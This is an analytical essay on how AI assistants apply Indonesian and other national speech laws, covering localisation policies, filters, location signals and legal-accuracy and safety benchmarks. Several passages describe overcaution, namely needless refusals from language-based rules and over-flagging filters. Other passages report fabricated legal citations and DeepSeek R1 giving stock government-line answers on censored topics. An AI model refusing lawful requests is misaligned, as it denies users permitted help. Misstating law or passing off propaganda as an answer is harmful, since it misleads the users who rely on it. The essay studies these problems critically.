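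Google's policy on prohibited uses of its AI bars users from violating applicable law, which puts the duty on them. In February 2024 an Indian minister said that an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi from Gemini, Google's assistant, had broken the country's rules. The next month Google said it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India, as it did in other countries with elections that year, which it described as a precaution. Users who asked an ordinary question about a candidate could be told to try Google Search, without learning whether the reason was a law, a complaint or a concern about mistakes.

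Meta has less control over its Llama models than OpenAI has over ChatGPT, because it has released their weights, the files needed to run them. Its licence forbids illegal use, but once a company in Surabaya has downloaded the weights, Meta can't add an Indonesian filter or display a notice. It can only decide whom to license. The terms for Llama 4, for example, withhold the usual rights from companies based in the European Union.

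xAI's acceptable use policy also asks users to comply with the law. The Grok scandal produced a more specific commitment, to block some images of real people in countries where they are illegal. This is much like YouTube's approach in 2012, except that it covers a whole type of output instead of a single file.

An instruction to obey the law doesn't help users much, because they have to obey it anyway. OpenAI's promise of a notice is more useful, since users can check whether one appears and journalists can collect the notices different people receive. It would be more useful still if OpenAI also published how often its products leave something out in each country, as the platforms do with posts.

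### Where a company can put a local rule

A company could use most of these methods to obey a removal order. An added instruction would go in the system prompt, the hidden text that steers the model in every conversation. Retraining would usually mean fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. The methods differ in how easily a user can notice the restriction, how quickly the company can undo it and how much else it affects.

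| Method | Can users see it? | Can the company undo it? | How precise is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a feature | Yes, the feature is gone | Quickly | Poor, because lawful uses go too |
| Output filter | They see a blocked answer, but often no reason | Quickly | Good for a name or a known image, poor for an idea |
| System prompt | Only if the company publishes it | Quickly | Depends on how the model interprets the wording |
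| Fine-tuning | Hardly at all, except by testing | More slowly, by returning to an older version or training again | Uncertain, because other answers may change |

One response is to withdraw the service, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later. A withdrawal is obvious to users, which puts pressure on both the company and the regulator to settle the dispute.

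Companies can reveal their filters by accident. Users of DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, have seen it start to answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen killings and then replace the answer with a refusal, because separate software removed the text the model had written. A company that wants to be open about a legal restriction could explain it when the software removes the answer.

A system prompt is easy to change, so mistakes are easy to introduce and to fix. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, fixed the problem quickly and began publishing its prompts. The incident shows that an instruction about one political subject can affect answers on unrelated ones. An instruction to "respect Indonesian religious sensitivities" might similarly affect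 answers about pork recipes.

Fine-tuning is the worst way to implement a legal restriction, because laws change. A model trained in 2024 to follow Article 28(2) of the ITE Law might have kept refusing posts long after the article lapsed, whereas a lawyer can correct a line in a filter or prompt the same day the law changes. Fine-tuning makes more sense for improving a model's language, because the provider wants that improvement to last and to affect every answer.

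### The Estonian and Emirati versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI has confirmed one localized version of ChatGPT, a pilot for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and ways of teaching. It is part of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for schools and universities. Nothing about the pilot suggests a conflict between Estonian law and OpenAI's policies. But under the Model Spec, OpenAI only encourages administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow its consumer promises, and this seems to include those running a school product. An Indonesian education ministry might therefore get more freedom over a student version than OpenAI allows itself over the public one.

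The second case is more contentious. On the day OpenAI published its localization statement, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI officials confirmed to the news site Semafor that the version was for government use. The more worrying details came from unnamed people, who said that it might include content restrictions and that the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The parties were still working out the details, so these reports don't describe a finished product.

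Whether such a chatbot would break OpenAI's promises depends largely on who runs it, which an ordinary user may not know. If OpenAI offered it to the public as ChatGPT, a built-in royalist position would contradict the promise to keep the balance of facts. If G42 or a ministry ran it for civil servants, that promise probably wouldn't apply, and the operator could openly instruct it to take the government's side. The red line against manipulation would still apply, but it is much vaguer.

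According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts its model for a local market through further training, because retraining it from the beginning would cost too much. Further training can teach the model Emirati Arabic and a preferred account of Emirati politics at the same time, which makes political changes harder to detect. Outsiders could look for them by putting the same questions to the Emirati and global versions, but only if someone gave them access to the Emirati version, which is meant for officials.

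The global ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE. OpenAI plans to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits something and to tell users when it does, which suggests that its local-law rule also applies outside special national versions. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law. That approach would restrict far more than necessary, because asking about gay rights doesn't promote anything. The Model Spec's version of the notice is better because it is written for an assistant that answers the rest of the question.

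OpenAI said in February that it was exploring pilots with other countries, but it did not name Indonesia or any other candidate. Two Indonesian companies, the telecoms operator Indosat and the technology group GoTo, have localized models themselves. In November 2024 they launched Sahabat-AI, a family of models for Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese and Sundanese, built on open models from Google and Meta. People in Jakarta choose the local restrictions for Sahabat-AI, and OpenAI's promises about notices and balance do not apply to it.

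Open models also limit what any government can achieve through a company's policy. Albergotti expects AI to be harder for countries to control than social media, partly because some models are now small enough to run on a phone and dissidents could pass around their own versions. He is probably right about determined users, but most people will keep using whichever assistant comes with their phone or messaging app, so its provider's choices about Indonesian law will affect far more people.

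## Can an assistant tell which country's law applies, and state it correctly?

To apply an Indonesian rule only in Indonesia, a provider first has to work out which users are there. This is usually easy for someone who lives in Jakarta and writes in Indonesian, but every available signal fails for some travellers, expatriates and VPN users. Even with the right country, an assistant may misstate the law. In a recent test on Thai law, the best models almost never invented statutes, but cheaper models often did. There seems to be no published test of any model on Indonesia's new Criminal Code.

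### What an assistant has to go on

The model works only from the text it receives, which doesn't include the user's network address. The provider can add a location to the hidden instructions, and it can use the address to decide whether to run a filter.

| Signal | What it shows | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Network (IP) address | Roughly where the connection joins the internet | A VPN can make a user in Jakarta appear to be in Singapore. An Australian in Bali on roaming data often appears to be in Australia. |
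| Account or billing country | Where the user signed up or pays | A student from Surabaya may keep her Indonesian account after moving to Melbourne, and a tourist keeps a foreign one. |
| Language | What the user likes to write in | Most foreigners in Bali don't write in Indonesian, while Indonesian domestic workers in Hong Kong often do. |
| Operator's instructions | Which market the product serves | An Indonesian airline's bot also answers passengers in Tokyo. |
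| What the user says | Often the exact place and the reason for asking | Most people don't mention where they are, and some will lie to get around a restriction. |

A provider can be fairly confident when several signals of a user's location agree. But an Indonesian account with an Australian IP address could belong to a student in Melbourne, a tourist on her way home or someone in Bandung using a VPN. VPN use doesn't show that a person is trying to evade a speech law, since Komdigi's blocks give people many other reasons to use one.

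Knowing a user's exact location wouldn't always settle which law matters. Indonesia's Criminal Code also covers information technology offences whose effects occur in Indonesia. If the student in Melbourne posts a hateful slogan to her followers in Medan, someone there could report her to the police, who might question her when she flies home.

### What models assume when nobody names a country

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tests what models do when language is almost the only clue to the country. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of religion or belief", and removed anything that pointed to a country. They gave each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese to four American models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Llama model) and three Chinese ones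 (DeepSeek-Chat and two small Qwen models).

Each model answered under three conditions: with no added system prompt, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator labelled each answer by the country whose rules it mainly used, without knowing which model wrote it. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

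| System prompt | Developers | English prompts answered with US rules | Chinese prompts answered with Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | American | 29.2% | 42.9% |
| None added | Chinese | 16.1% | 61.7% |
| Helpful and concise | American | 30.0% | 44.6% |
| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 18.9% | 46.1% |
| One answer only | American | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| One answer only | Chinese | 81.1% | 46.1% |

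When the models had to give one answer, they used US rules for 74.5% of the English prompts and Chinese rules for 53.3% of the Chinese ones. Most of the other Chinese-language answers were general and named no country. When the models didn't have to give one answer, most of the English answers compared several countries or stayed general, which is much safer for a user whose country the model doesn't know.

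All seven models leaned the same way under every condition. DeepSeek and Qwen also used American rules more often in English than in Chinese, so choosing a model from a particular country doesn't remove the problem.

The audit has some limits. Real users usually write more than a noun phrase, and they can correct a wrong assumption in their next message. Wang and Suresh also couldn't see any instructions the providers had added, so they can't separate the effect of language from that of hidden localization.

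They didn't test Indonesian. I suspect it would behave more like Chinese than English, because most writing in Indonesian comes from one country. A user in Yogyakarta who asks in Indonesian whether she can post a joke about the Prophet would then usually get an answer based on Indonesian law. If she asks in English, she might get an account of the First Amendment, which protects almost any such joke in the United States. A Malay speaker in Johor could be given Indonesian law by mistake, since a short question in Malay can look a lot like Indonesian.

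Operators often instruct customer service bots to answer briefly and directly. In the study, telling assistants to give one answer raised the share of answers based on a single country's rules from between 35% and 44% to more than 70%. An Indonesian bank can avoid much of this risk by naming the country in its bot's instructions. For a general assistant, Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the user's location or stating which country the answer covers. They accept that constant questions would annoy people, so it makes sense to ask only when the answer depends on the country.

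### How many people a language rule would get wrong

Suppose a provider decides to refuse jokes about religion whenever the request is in Indonesian. The following numbers are hypothetical. In one month, 100,000 people who are in Indonesia or write in Indonesian ask for such a joke, once each:

| Where the user is | Language of the request | Users | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 80,000 | Refuses |
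| Indonesia | English or another language | 15,000 | Allows |
| Abroad | Indonesian | 5,000 | Refuses |

Under the rule, the assistant refuses 85,000 people. About 6% of them (5,000) are outside Indonesia, so refusing them is a mistake even if one accepts the rule's purpose. The rule misses 15,000 of the 95,000 people in Indonesia, or about 16%. The miss rate would be far higher for a villa company in Bali whose guests mostly write in English.

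These errors are small compared with the number of needless refusals. If 2% of the users in Indonesia would publish a joke that a court might punish, and everyone abroad is safe, then 1,900 requests are risky. The rule stops 1,600 of them and misses 300. Its other 83,400 refusals prevent no offence.

Better location data wouldn't fix this. If the provider knew everyone's location and refused all 95,000 people in Indonesia, it would stop all 1,900 risky requests, but needless refusals would rise from 83,400 to 93,100. The rule is bad mainly because it treats every joke about religion as a likely crime. The 2% share of risky requests is invented, but the conclusion would hold for any small share.

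### How accurately models state local law

An assistant that knows the user is in Indonesia could explain the law and let her decide, if it gets the law right. Older models' accuracy varied widely by place, even among English-speaking countries. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems from Reddit posts about housing, work, family, crime and traffic. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to solve each problem as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, for 900 answers in total.

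Each answer was supposed to cite and summarise a specific provision, if one applied. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as citing the wrong subsection, but the rate of major errors also rose, from 24% for Los Angeles to 37% for London and 46% for Sydney. In Sydney, all 32 answers that cited the state tenancy law contained an error, compared with about 39% of those that cited Australia's national employment law. Curran and colleagues suspect that models do worse on smaller jurisdictions because people write less about their laws online.

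That study couldn't show whether asking in the local language helps. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) compared the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, with Saudi Arabia's data protection law, using 120 questions in both Arabic and English. Because of usage limits, it collected only 372 of 720 planned answers from three free models, including just 55 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked which article covered a subject, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7% to 40% for the Saudi law. The language of the question made no consistent difference, so an Indonesian user can't assume that switching between English and Indonesian will produce a more accurate answer.

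The wrong answers were hard to spot. The model rated its confidence at 0.8 or higher for 91% of the fabricated citations, and many of the wrong article numbers were close to the right ones. The models did worst when Alrajeh asked which article of the Saudi statute set a deadline that appears only in the implementing regulations. They fabricated an answer in six of nine cases. An assistant could make a similarly plausible mistake about Indonesian law by citing an article of the ITE Law for the 24-hour removal deadline, which is in MR5.

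Better models have since made invented citations much rarer. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, tested 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions and graded them out of 10 with the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme. Thai law is a fairly good comparison for Indonesia, since Thailand is another Southeast Asian country with its own legal language and a large body of statutes. Their leaderboard as of 13 November 2026 shows a wide gap between models:

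| | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Score from memory | 7.40 | 3.92 |
| Score with a search tool for the law | 7.78 | 6.39 |

Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory and invented none of them. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a much smaller open-weight model, invented 53% of its citations. But a real section can still be the wrong one. No model scored above 0.60 from memory, where 1 means a perfect match with the sections the court relied on.

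The search tool helped 27 of the 33 models. Of the six that did worse with it, five seldom or never used it, and one retrieved text it couldn't apply. Answering a question with search cost from a tenth of a cent to $1.74, so a small Indonesian operator that picks the cheapest model may give its customers far worse legal information than a leading assistant would.

Models may also be less reliable on court rulings than on statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator found that models hallucinated 14.8% of their mentions of laws and 66.9% of their mentions of precedents. An assistant that explains defamation in Indonesia needs both the statute and the court's rulings, because the Constitutional Court narrowed the old offence in 2025.

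There is little evidence on how well assistants handle Indonesian law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues reviewed 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions, none of them Indonesian. On a smaller scale, researchers at Gadjah Mada University compared AI tools on 200 legal questions. ASK, made by the Indonesian legal publisher Hukumonline, answered 165 correctly, compared with 116 for GPT-4o and 46 for GPT-3.5 (Alfandy and Hardenta, *CTRL UGM Research Team*). The researchers presented the results in November 2024 at an event held with Hukumonline, which had an obvious interest in them. The results suggest that a specialised tool can beat a general one, but both GPT models are now old, and the new Criminal Code wasn't yet in force at the time of the test.

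### Old law in the training data

The January 2026 change to Indonesia's Criminal Code makes this harder. The old Code had been in force for more than 80 years (Karmini, *Indonesia's new penal code takes effect, marking historic break with colonial law*, Associated Press, 2026), so decades of judgments, textbooks and news stories describe it. Many pages about the new Code are also out of date. For example, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Indonesia's New Criminal Code and Intellectual Property* (2023) describes the old Code as "currently in effect", which was correct when the law firm published it. A model that learned that sentence in training or found it in a web search could easily repeat it today.

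For example, LLMpedia's *Indonesia's Criminal Code*, an encyclopedia entry that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory, lists the Code's status as "Amended" and dates the original to 1945. Its summary does not indicate that a new Code has replaced the old one. *CLaw* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2025) found a similar problem with Chinese law, where OpenAI's models often cited repealed or invented provisions.

An answer that cites Article 156a is easy to check because the article no longer exists, but an error is much harder to catch when the article number is correct and the wording is outdated. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the right sections of Thai law, but sometimes in the wrong version. When an amendment had changed the relevant rule, the wrong version lowered scores by 0.45 points out of 10, though the models' citations matched the court's almost as well as with the correct version.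 When only the wording had changed, the wrong version did not lower scores.

Indonesia amended Article 300 in 2026, so an assistant that relied on the 2023 text would cite the right article but wrongly warn a user that criticising a religious doctrine might be a crime.

Models can also make the opposite error and apply a new law to a case governed by the old one. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from the years after China's Civil Code took effect in 2021. They sampled cases governed by the old law and cases governed by the new one, and asked nine models which provisions applied. Every model scored above 70% on the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law ones. The models could usually tell which version a provision came from when asked directly, so their errors came mostly from failing to apply what they knew.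 Hints about the timing of the law raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 13% to about 50%.

China's new Code was several years old by the time of that test, so models had been trained on a lot of text about it. Indonesia's is less than a year old, and models may not yet favour it in the same way. Assistants may also mislead users about older posts. APSN carried a report that cases begun before 2 January 2026 would continue under the old framework. An assistant that repeats this without mentioning that the new law usually applies under Article 3 of the Code could lead someone charged over a 2025 post to miss a good defence.

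The law may soon change again. People filed at least 10 petitions against the new criminal and criminal procedure codes within four days of the codes taking effect, according to *New KUHP, KUHAP meets legal pushback in Constitutional Court* (Hanung, 2026). A provider that wants its assistant to explain Indonesian speech law should therefore supply the current official text, with dates, instead of relying on the model's memory or an ordinary web search. It could also follow Alrajeh's suggestion and check every cited article against that text before the user sees the answer. Checking article numbers would catch a citation to Article 156a, but the provider would also have to compare the assistant's explanation with the article's wording to catch the outdated reading of Article 300.

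## How do models behave on Indonesian and other regional norms?

Most tests of language models on Indonesian topics measure how often the models write things that Indonesians would consider harmful. Models built for the region weren't reliably safer than general ones, and most did worse in Javanese than in formal Indonesian. These tests provide little evidence about over-refusal (refusing lawful, harmless requests). No published experiment seems to have compared an assistant's answers to the same request about religion or politics from Jakarta and from elsewhere, so it is unclear how much a user's location changes the answer.

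### The IndoSafety results

For *IndoSafety* (2025), Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues collected 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian meant to elicit harmful answers. They translated and adapted more than half from English safety tests, for example by changing an uncle's name from DeShawn to Slamet. The other 1,042 are specific to Indonesia and cover topics such as its religions, ethnic groups, history and supernatural beliefs. The researchers wrote 321 of these by hand and generated the rest with an open model, QwQ-32B. They had also considered GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, but both models' safety filters blocked the sensitive material.

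They then produced versions of 500 of the prompts in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and native speakers corrected the machine translations. With the formal originals, there are 2,500 prompts in five language varieties. Tens of millions of people speak Javanese and Sundanese, mostly on Java, and Minangkabau comes from West Sumatra.

GPT-4o graded ten models' answers to the prompts using yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer insulted a religion. An answer counted as unsafe if it got a "yes" on any question. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The "first set" column covers the 2,014 prompts that the researchers didn't reuse in the five-variety set, and a dash means they didn't test the model in that language.

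| Model | First set (formal) | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | – | – | – |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | 8.5 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.6 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.4 | 11.4 | 13.2 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 11.6 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| SEA-LION v3 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 | – |
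| SahabatAI 9B | 19.3 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.1 | 15.0 | 18.2 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4 | 19.8 | 19.8 | – | – | – |
| Sailor2 8B | 36.7 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | – |

Sailor2, which specialises in Southeast Asian languages, did worst by a wide margin. The Indonesian model SahabatAI builds on Google's Gemma 2, which has the lowest rate in the table. More surprisingly, SahabatAI's rate on the first set was almost four times as high, so local development evidently doesn't guarantee local safety. A plausible reason for the higher rate is that SahabatAI's developers concentrated on language and didn't match Google's safety training, though Azmi and colleagues didn't test this.

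SahabatAI also did far worse in Sundanese than in formal Indonesian. On the Indonesia-specific prompts alone, 54.5% of its Sundanese answers counted as unsafe, compared with about a quarter of its formal Indonesian ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku varied less across languages, although GPT-4o's unsafe rate doubled in Minangkabau. Small gaps in the table don't mean much, because with 500 prompts, a rate near 10% has a margin of error of about ±2.6 percentage points.

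All ten models date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models treat Indonesian users. The pattern across languages is more useful, as a warning that a provider that tests its Indonesian safeguards only in standard Indonesian could miss most of their failures.

Azmi and colleagues then tried to make Sailor2 safer by fine-tuning it, in a single pass, on safe answers that GPT-4o wrote to the 2,014 leftover prompts. Its unsafe answers to the 500 formal prompts fell from 201 to 35. They also fell from 196 to 45 in Javanese and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese, even though all the training text was in formal Indonesian. Misinformation improved least, with unsafe answers to formal prompts falling from 33 to 15. Scores on six Indonesian tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

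An Indonesian operator could copy this cheap method, but the result may overstate how well it works. Every training prompt was harmful, and GPT-4o's instructions were to reject prejudice firmly or even decline the request. A model trained only on such examples could learn to decline anything that mentions religion, and an exam that counts correct answers wouldn't reveal the problem. GPT-4o also wrote the training answers and graded the results, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Azmi and colleagues acknowledge the risk of relying on one model as judge, but they compared its grades with human ones on 200 prompts and found close agreement.

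### What counts as unsafe

The rates depend heavily on the grading questions, which mix harm with offence, illegality and unpopular opinion. The first two columns below summarise some of these questions, and the third gives hypothetical examples.

| Subject | An answer is unsafe if it... | An ordinary answer that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Religious insult | could offend believers if someone published it | Why Muslims reject the Trinity |
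| Conversion | encourages someone to abandon their religion | A Catholic's case for why a Muslim friend should convert |
| Separatism | supports separation from Indonesia | The best arguments for Papuan independence |
| Disputed history | leans towards one version and ignores others | One historian's theory of who planned the 1965 coup attempt |
| Supernatural practices | gives instructions for a practice that science hasn't verified | How a Javanese family prepares offerings to its ancestors |
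| Misinformation | covers a subject best left to a doctor or lawyer | What Article 300 of the Criminal Code forbids |

Some of these rules are stricter than Indonesian law, which lets people change religion and now exempts scholarly statements that avoid hostile wording. The question about offending believers does not exempt such statements.

On separatism, Azmi and colleagues expect a model to refuse. An essay supporting Scottish independence would be unremarkable in Britain, but Indonesian courts have jailed Papuans for raising an independence flag. Refusing might therefore protect a user in Papua, but it also suppresses speech the government wants suppressed, and the score doesn't show which of these a refusal does. Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology, raises the same difficulty, because an answer fails if its interpretation "deviates" from Pancasila's values, an accusation Suharto's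 government made against its critics for decades.

For several categories, GPT-4o also had to decide whether publishing an answer would risk breaking Indonesian law or government policy. This makes legal risk part of the definition of safety, so the scores depend on when the test was run. The ITE Law's speech offences were still in force at the time, so an answer that criticises a religious doctrine might have counted as a legal risk then but not now. GPT-4o was not given the text of the law, so its verdicts depended on its own knowledge of it.

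Other questions are easier to defend because they cover ethnic stereotypes, arguments for religious discrimination and instructions for disrupting worship, all of which can hurt members of small minorities. A model that does badly on these questions has a real problem.

A high safety score could therefore come from avoiding harm, repeating respectable opinion, or refusing many prompts. A model that declined all 2,514 prompts would have an unsafe rate of about zero and score better than Gemma 2. Researchers have built tests of over-refusal for English, using harmless questions that sound dangerous. Azmi and colleagues say they left out this kind of test, so their results can't show whether Gemma 2's responses were sensibly cautious or overcautious.

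### Filters and local taboos

Providers and operators often rely on filters, so it matters whether these filters recognise local norms. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested this in eight languages, including Indonesian and English. It measured each filter's accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the filter ranks harmful items above the rest.

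For part of the benchmark, native speakers wrote pairs of prompts about the same local subject, one safe and one harmful. Filters did fairly well on these. LlamaGuard-3 8B, a filter from Meta, scored 98.5 on the Indonesian prompts and flagged none of the safe ones, so mentioning an Indonesian festival or politician was not enough to trigger it.

Taboos were much harder. The researchers listed things that people shouldn't do in each country and generated requests to encourage or explain them, such as an article urging everyone to do something considered rude. Four Indonesian students labelled each of the 215 requests about Indonesia. Of these, 35 were harmful, 76 were safe and 104, nearly half, were "sensitive", meaning that they might upset some people or that the annotators couldn't agree. Since Indonesians couldn't always agree on what their own culture forbids, a foreign company shouldn't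 expect to capture it in a simple list.

The next table gives the results for these requests in Indonesian. The counts are calculated from Tasawong and colleagues' published error rates. As in their study, a flag on a sensitive request is scored as a mistake.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught (of 35) | Other requests flagged (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 1 | 3 |
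| Google Model Armor | 4 | 18 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 18 | 13 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 21 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B, used as a filter | 34 | 98 |

OpenAI's filter has categories for things like violence and sexual content but none for bad manners, and it caught nothing. Gemma 3 caught nearly everything, but it also flagged more than half of the requests it should have allowed. These included 26 of the 76 requests that the annotators considered plainly safe, as well as borderline ones.

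Whether a missed taboo is a failure depends on the taboo. The annotation rules count a text as harmful if it conflicts with a country's traditions or culture, even if it hurts nobody. A request to mock a Bangkok museum as creepy and not worth visiting counted as harmful. So did a request for a blog post telling people in Myanmar that criticising Buddhism is acceptable. That post would defend free speech, and a filter trained to catch the request would enforce one side of a political argument.

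In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built filters for the region. They used language models to write and label about 870,000 training examples per language, covering food, festivals, politics and other local subjects. Native speakers checked a sample and rated about 80% of it high quality and 8% poor. The largest version, SEA-Guard-12B, was better on average at spotting culturally harmful prompts than every existing filter in their comparison.

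Its results for Indonesia include many false alarms. On the English versions of the same 215 taboo requests, SEA-Guard-12B scored 79.6, compared with 64.7 for LlamaGuard-3 8B. At its standard setting, it caught all 35 harmful requests but also flagged 106 of the other 180, or 58.9%. On everyday safety prompts in Indonesian, unrelated to local culture, it flagged 30.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 11.6% for LlamaGuard-3.

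An operator could lower these error rates by flagging a request only when the filter is more confident. This would probably work because SEA-Guard, judging by its high score of 79.6, usually ranks harmful requests near the top. But an operator that installs it without adjustment could refuse many ordinary Indonesian requests in an effort to be culturally sensitive.

The results also depend on what the operator does with flagged prompts. In the earlier benchmark, Tasawong and colleagues put LlamaGuard-3 in front of a Gemma 3 model and compared two ways of handling them. Blocking flagged prompts raised the share of safe answers from 91.5% to 96.8% but cut the share of prompts that got a real answer from 79.2% to 61.8%. Passing them to the model with a warning raised safe answers to 94.7% and cut real answers to 69.3%. Some of the lost answers were to harmful prompts, so not all of the drop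 is a drawback. Still, a warning seems the better choice for a filter that makes as many mistakes as these do.

The same benchmark has somewhat newer results for whole models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, but only as averages across the region. On general prompts in Southeast Asian languages, 98.4% of GPT-4.1's answers counted as safe, compared with 81.8% on prompts about local subjects. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 97.2% and 87.1%. The researchers used different filters to grade the two sets, so some of the drop may come from the grading. GPT-4.1 answered 73.1% of the local prompts, but that rate combines safe and harmful prompts, so we can't tell how many of its refusals were unnecessary.

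### Country-specific answers elsewhere

The clearest evidence that a model can apply one country's political restrictions comes from China. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studies DeepSeek R1 and distinguishes "global" censorship, which is common to nearly all models, from "local" censorship, which is specific to one developer. Refusals to explain how to hack a bank are an example of the first, and refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square are an example of the second.

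To find local cases, the researchers drew sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on these topics from GPT-4o, Reddit and Twitter, and threw out any that GPT-4o, o3-mini-high or a Llama model treated as unsafe. They then kept only the questions that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 in English. The restrictions therefore cover many subjects, but this count isn't a refusal rate because the researchers selected the questions for being censored.

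R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these questions. For the other 97.3% it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer that favoured the Chinese government. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. Counting only refusals would have missed these stock answers.

The behaviour also persisted when people downloaded R1 and ran it themselves. An Indonesian company that builds a homework helper on R1 could therefore unintentionally give pupils in Medan the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, for reasons unrelated to Indonesian law.

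Language alone can change whether a chatbot answers. In 2023, Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh put political questions to several chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Google's Bard, which later became Gemini, usually refused Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin. This is close to the comparison needed for Indonesia, but the subject was different and Bard no longer exists.

Global rules can also be too permissive for some users. The Guardian reported in October 2026 that chatbots had removed a hijab from an image but refused some requests to remove a dress. The companies may have written their rules with nudity in mind, which would explain the difference. But a realistic picture of a woman bareheaded could be humiliating if she never appears in public without a hijab, and neither she nor the woman in the dress agreed to the change. A rule against altering an identifiable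 person's clothing to expose them against their wishes would cover both cases without requiring the company to decide what Islam requires. In the Bangkok museum case, by contrast, the supposed harm had no victim.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

None of these studies varied only the country stated in a request, with Indonesia as one of the countries. The closest is a side experiment in SEA-SafeguardBench, in which Tasawong and colleagues told three models to consider a named country's culture when classifying the taboo requests. A model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text improved by 7.3 points in regional languages, while GPT-4o got 1.5 points worse and Llama 3.3 got 2.7 points worse. Telling a model to consider local culture doesn't give it the knowledge to do so. The models only classified the requests, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have answered users.

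A better experiment would start with groups of closely matched requests:

| Group | Example | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Religious humour | A TikTok joke about Jesus's hair, with versions for other religions | Shows whether location matters, and whether it matters more for some religions |
| Political insult | A limerick calling the president a thief, with versions for other countries' leaders | Separates protection of Indonesia's president from general politeness |
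| Religious explanation | A neutral account of Ahmadi beliefs | Measures over-refusal |
| Banned by company policy only | A campaign leaflet that exploits young voters' worries | Refusals shouldn't depend on the country |
| Banned by both | A pamphlet urging violence against Christians | Shows whether safeguards weaken in some languages |
| Unrelated | A joke about a football referee | Provides a baseline |

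Researchers would send each request in English, Indonesian and Javanese, and repeat each version with the location set to Jakarta, set to Melbourne and left out. They need to test every combination because language alone affects which country's rules a model assumes, as Wang and Suresh's audit showed. The most informative combinations are a request in English from Jakarta and one in Indonesian from Melbourne.

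The researchers should signal the user's location in more than one way. Writing "I live in Jakarta" in a prompt tests how the model responds to a stated location, but it wouldn't trigger a filter that depends on the user's network address. To test for such filters, the researchers would need real accounts and connections in both cities, as well as access through the developer interface. If the consumer app refuses a request in Jakarta that the developer interface answers, the cause is probably a filter or hidden instruction rather than the model's training.

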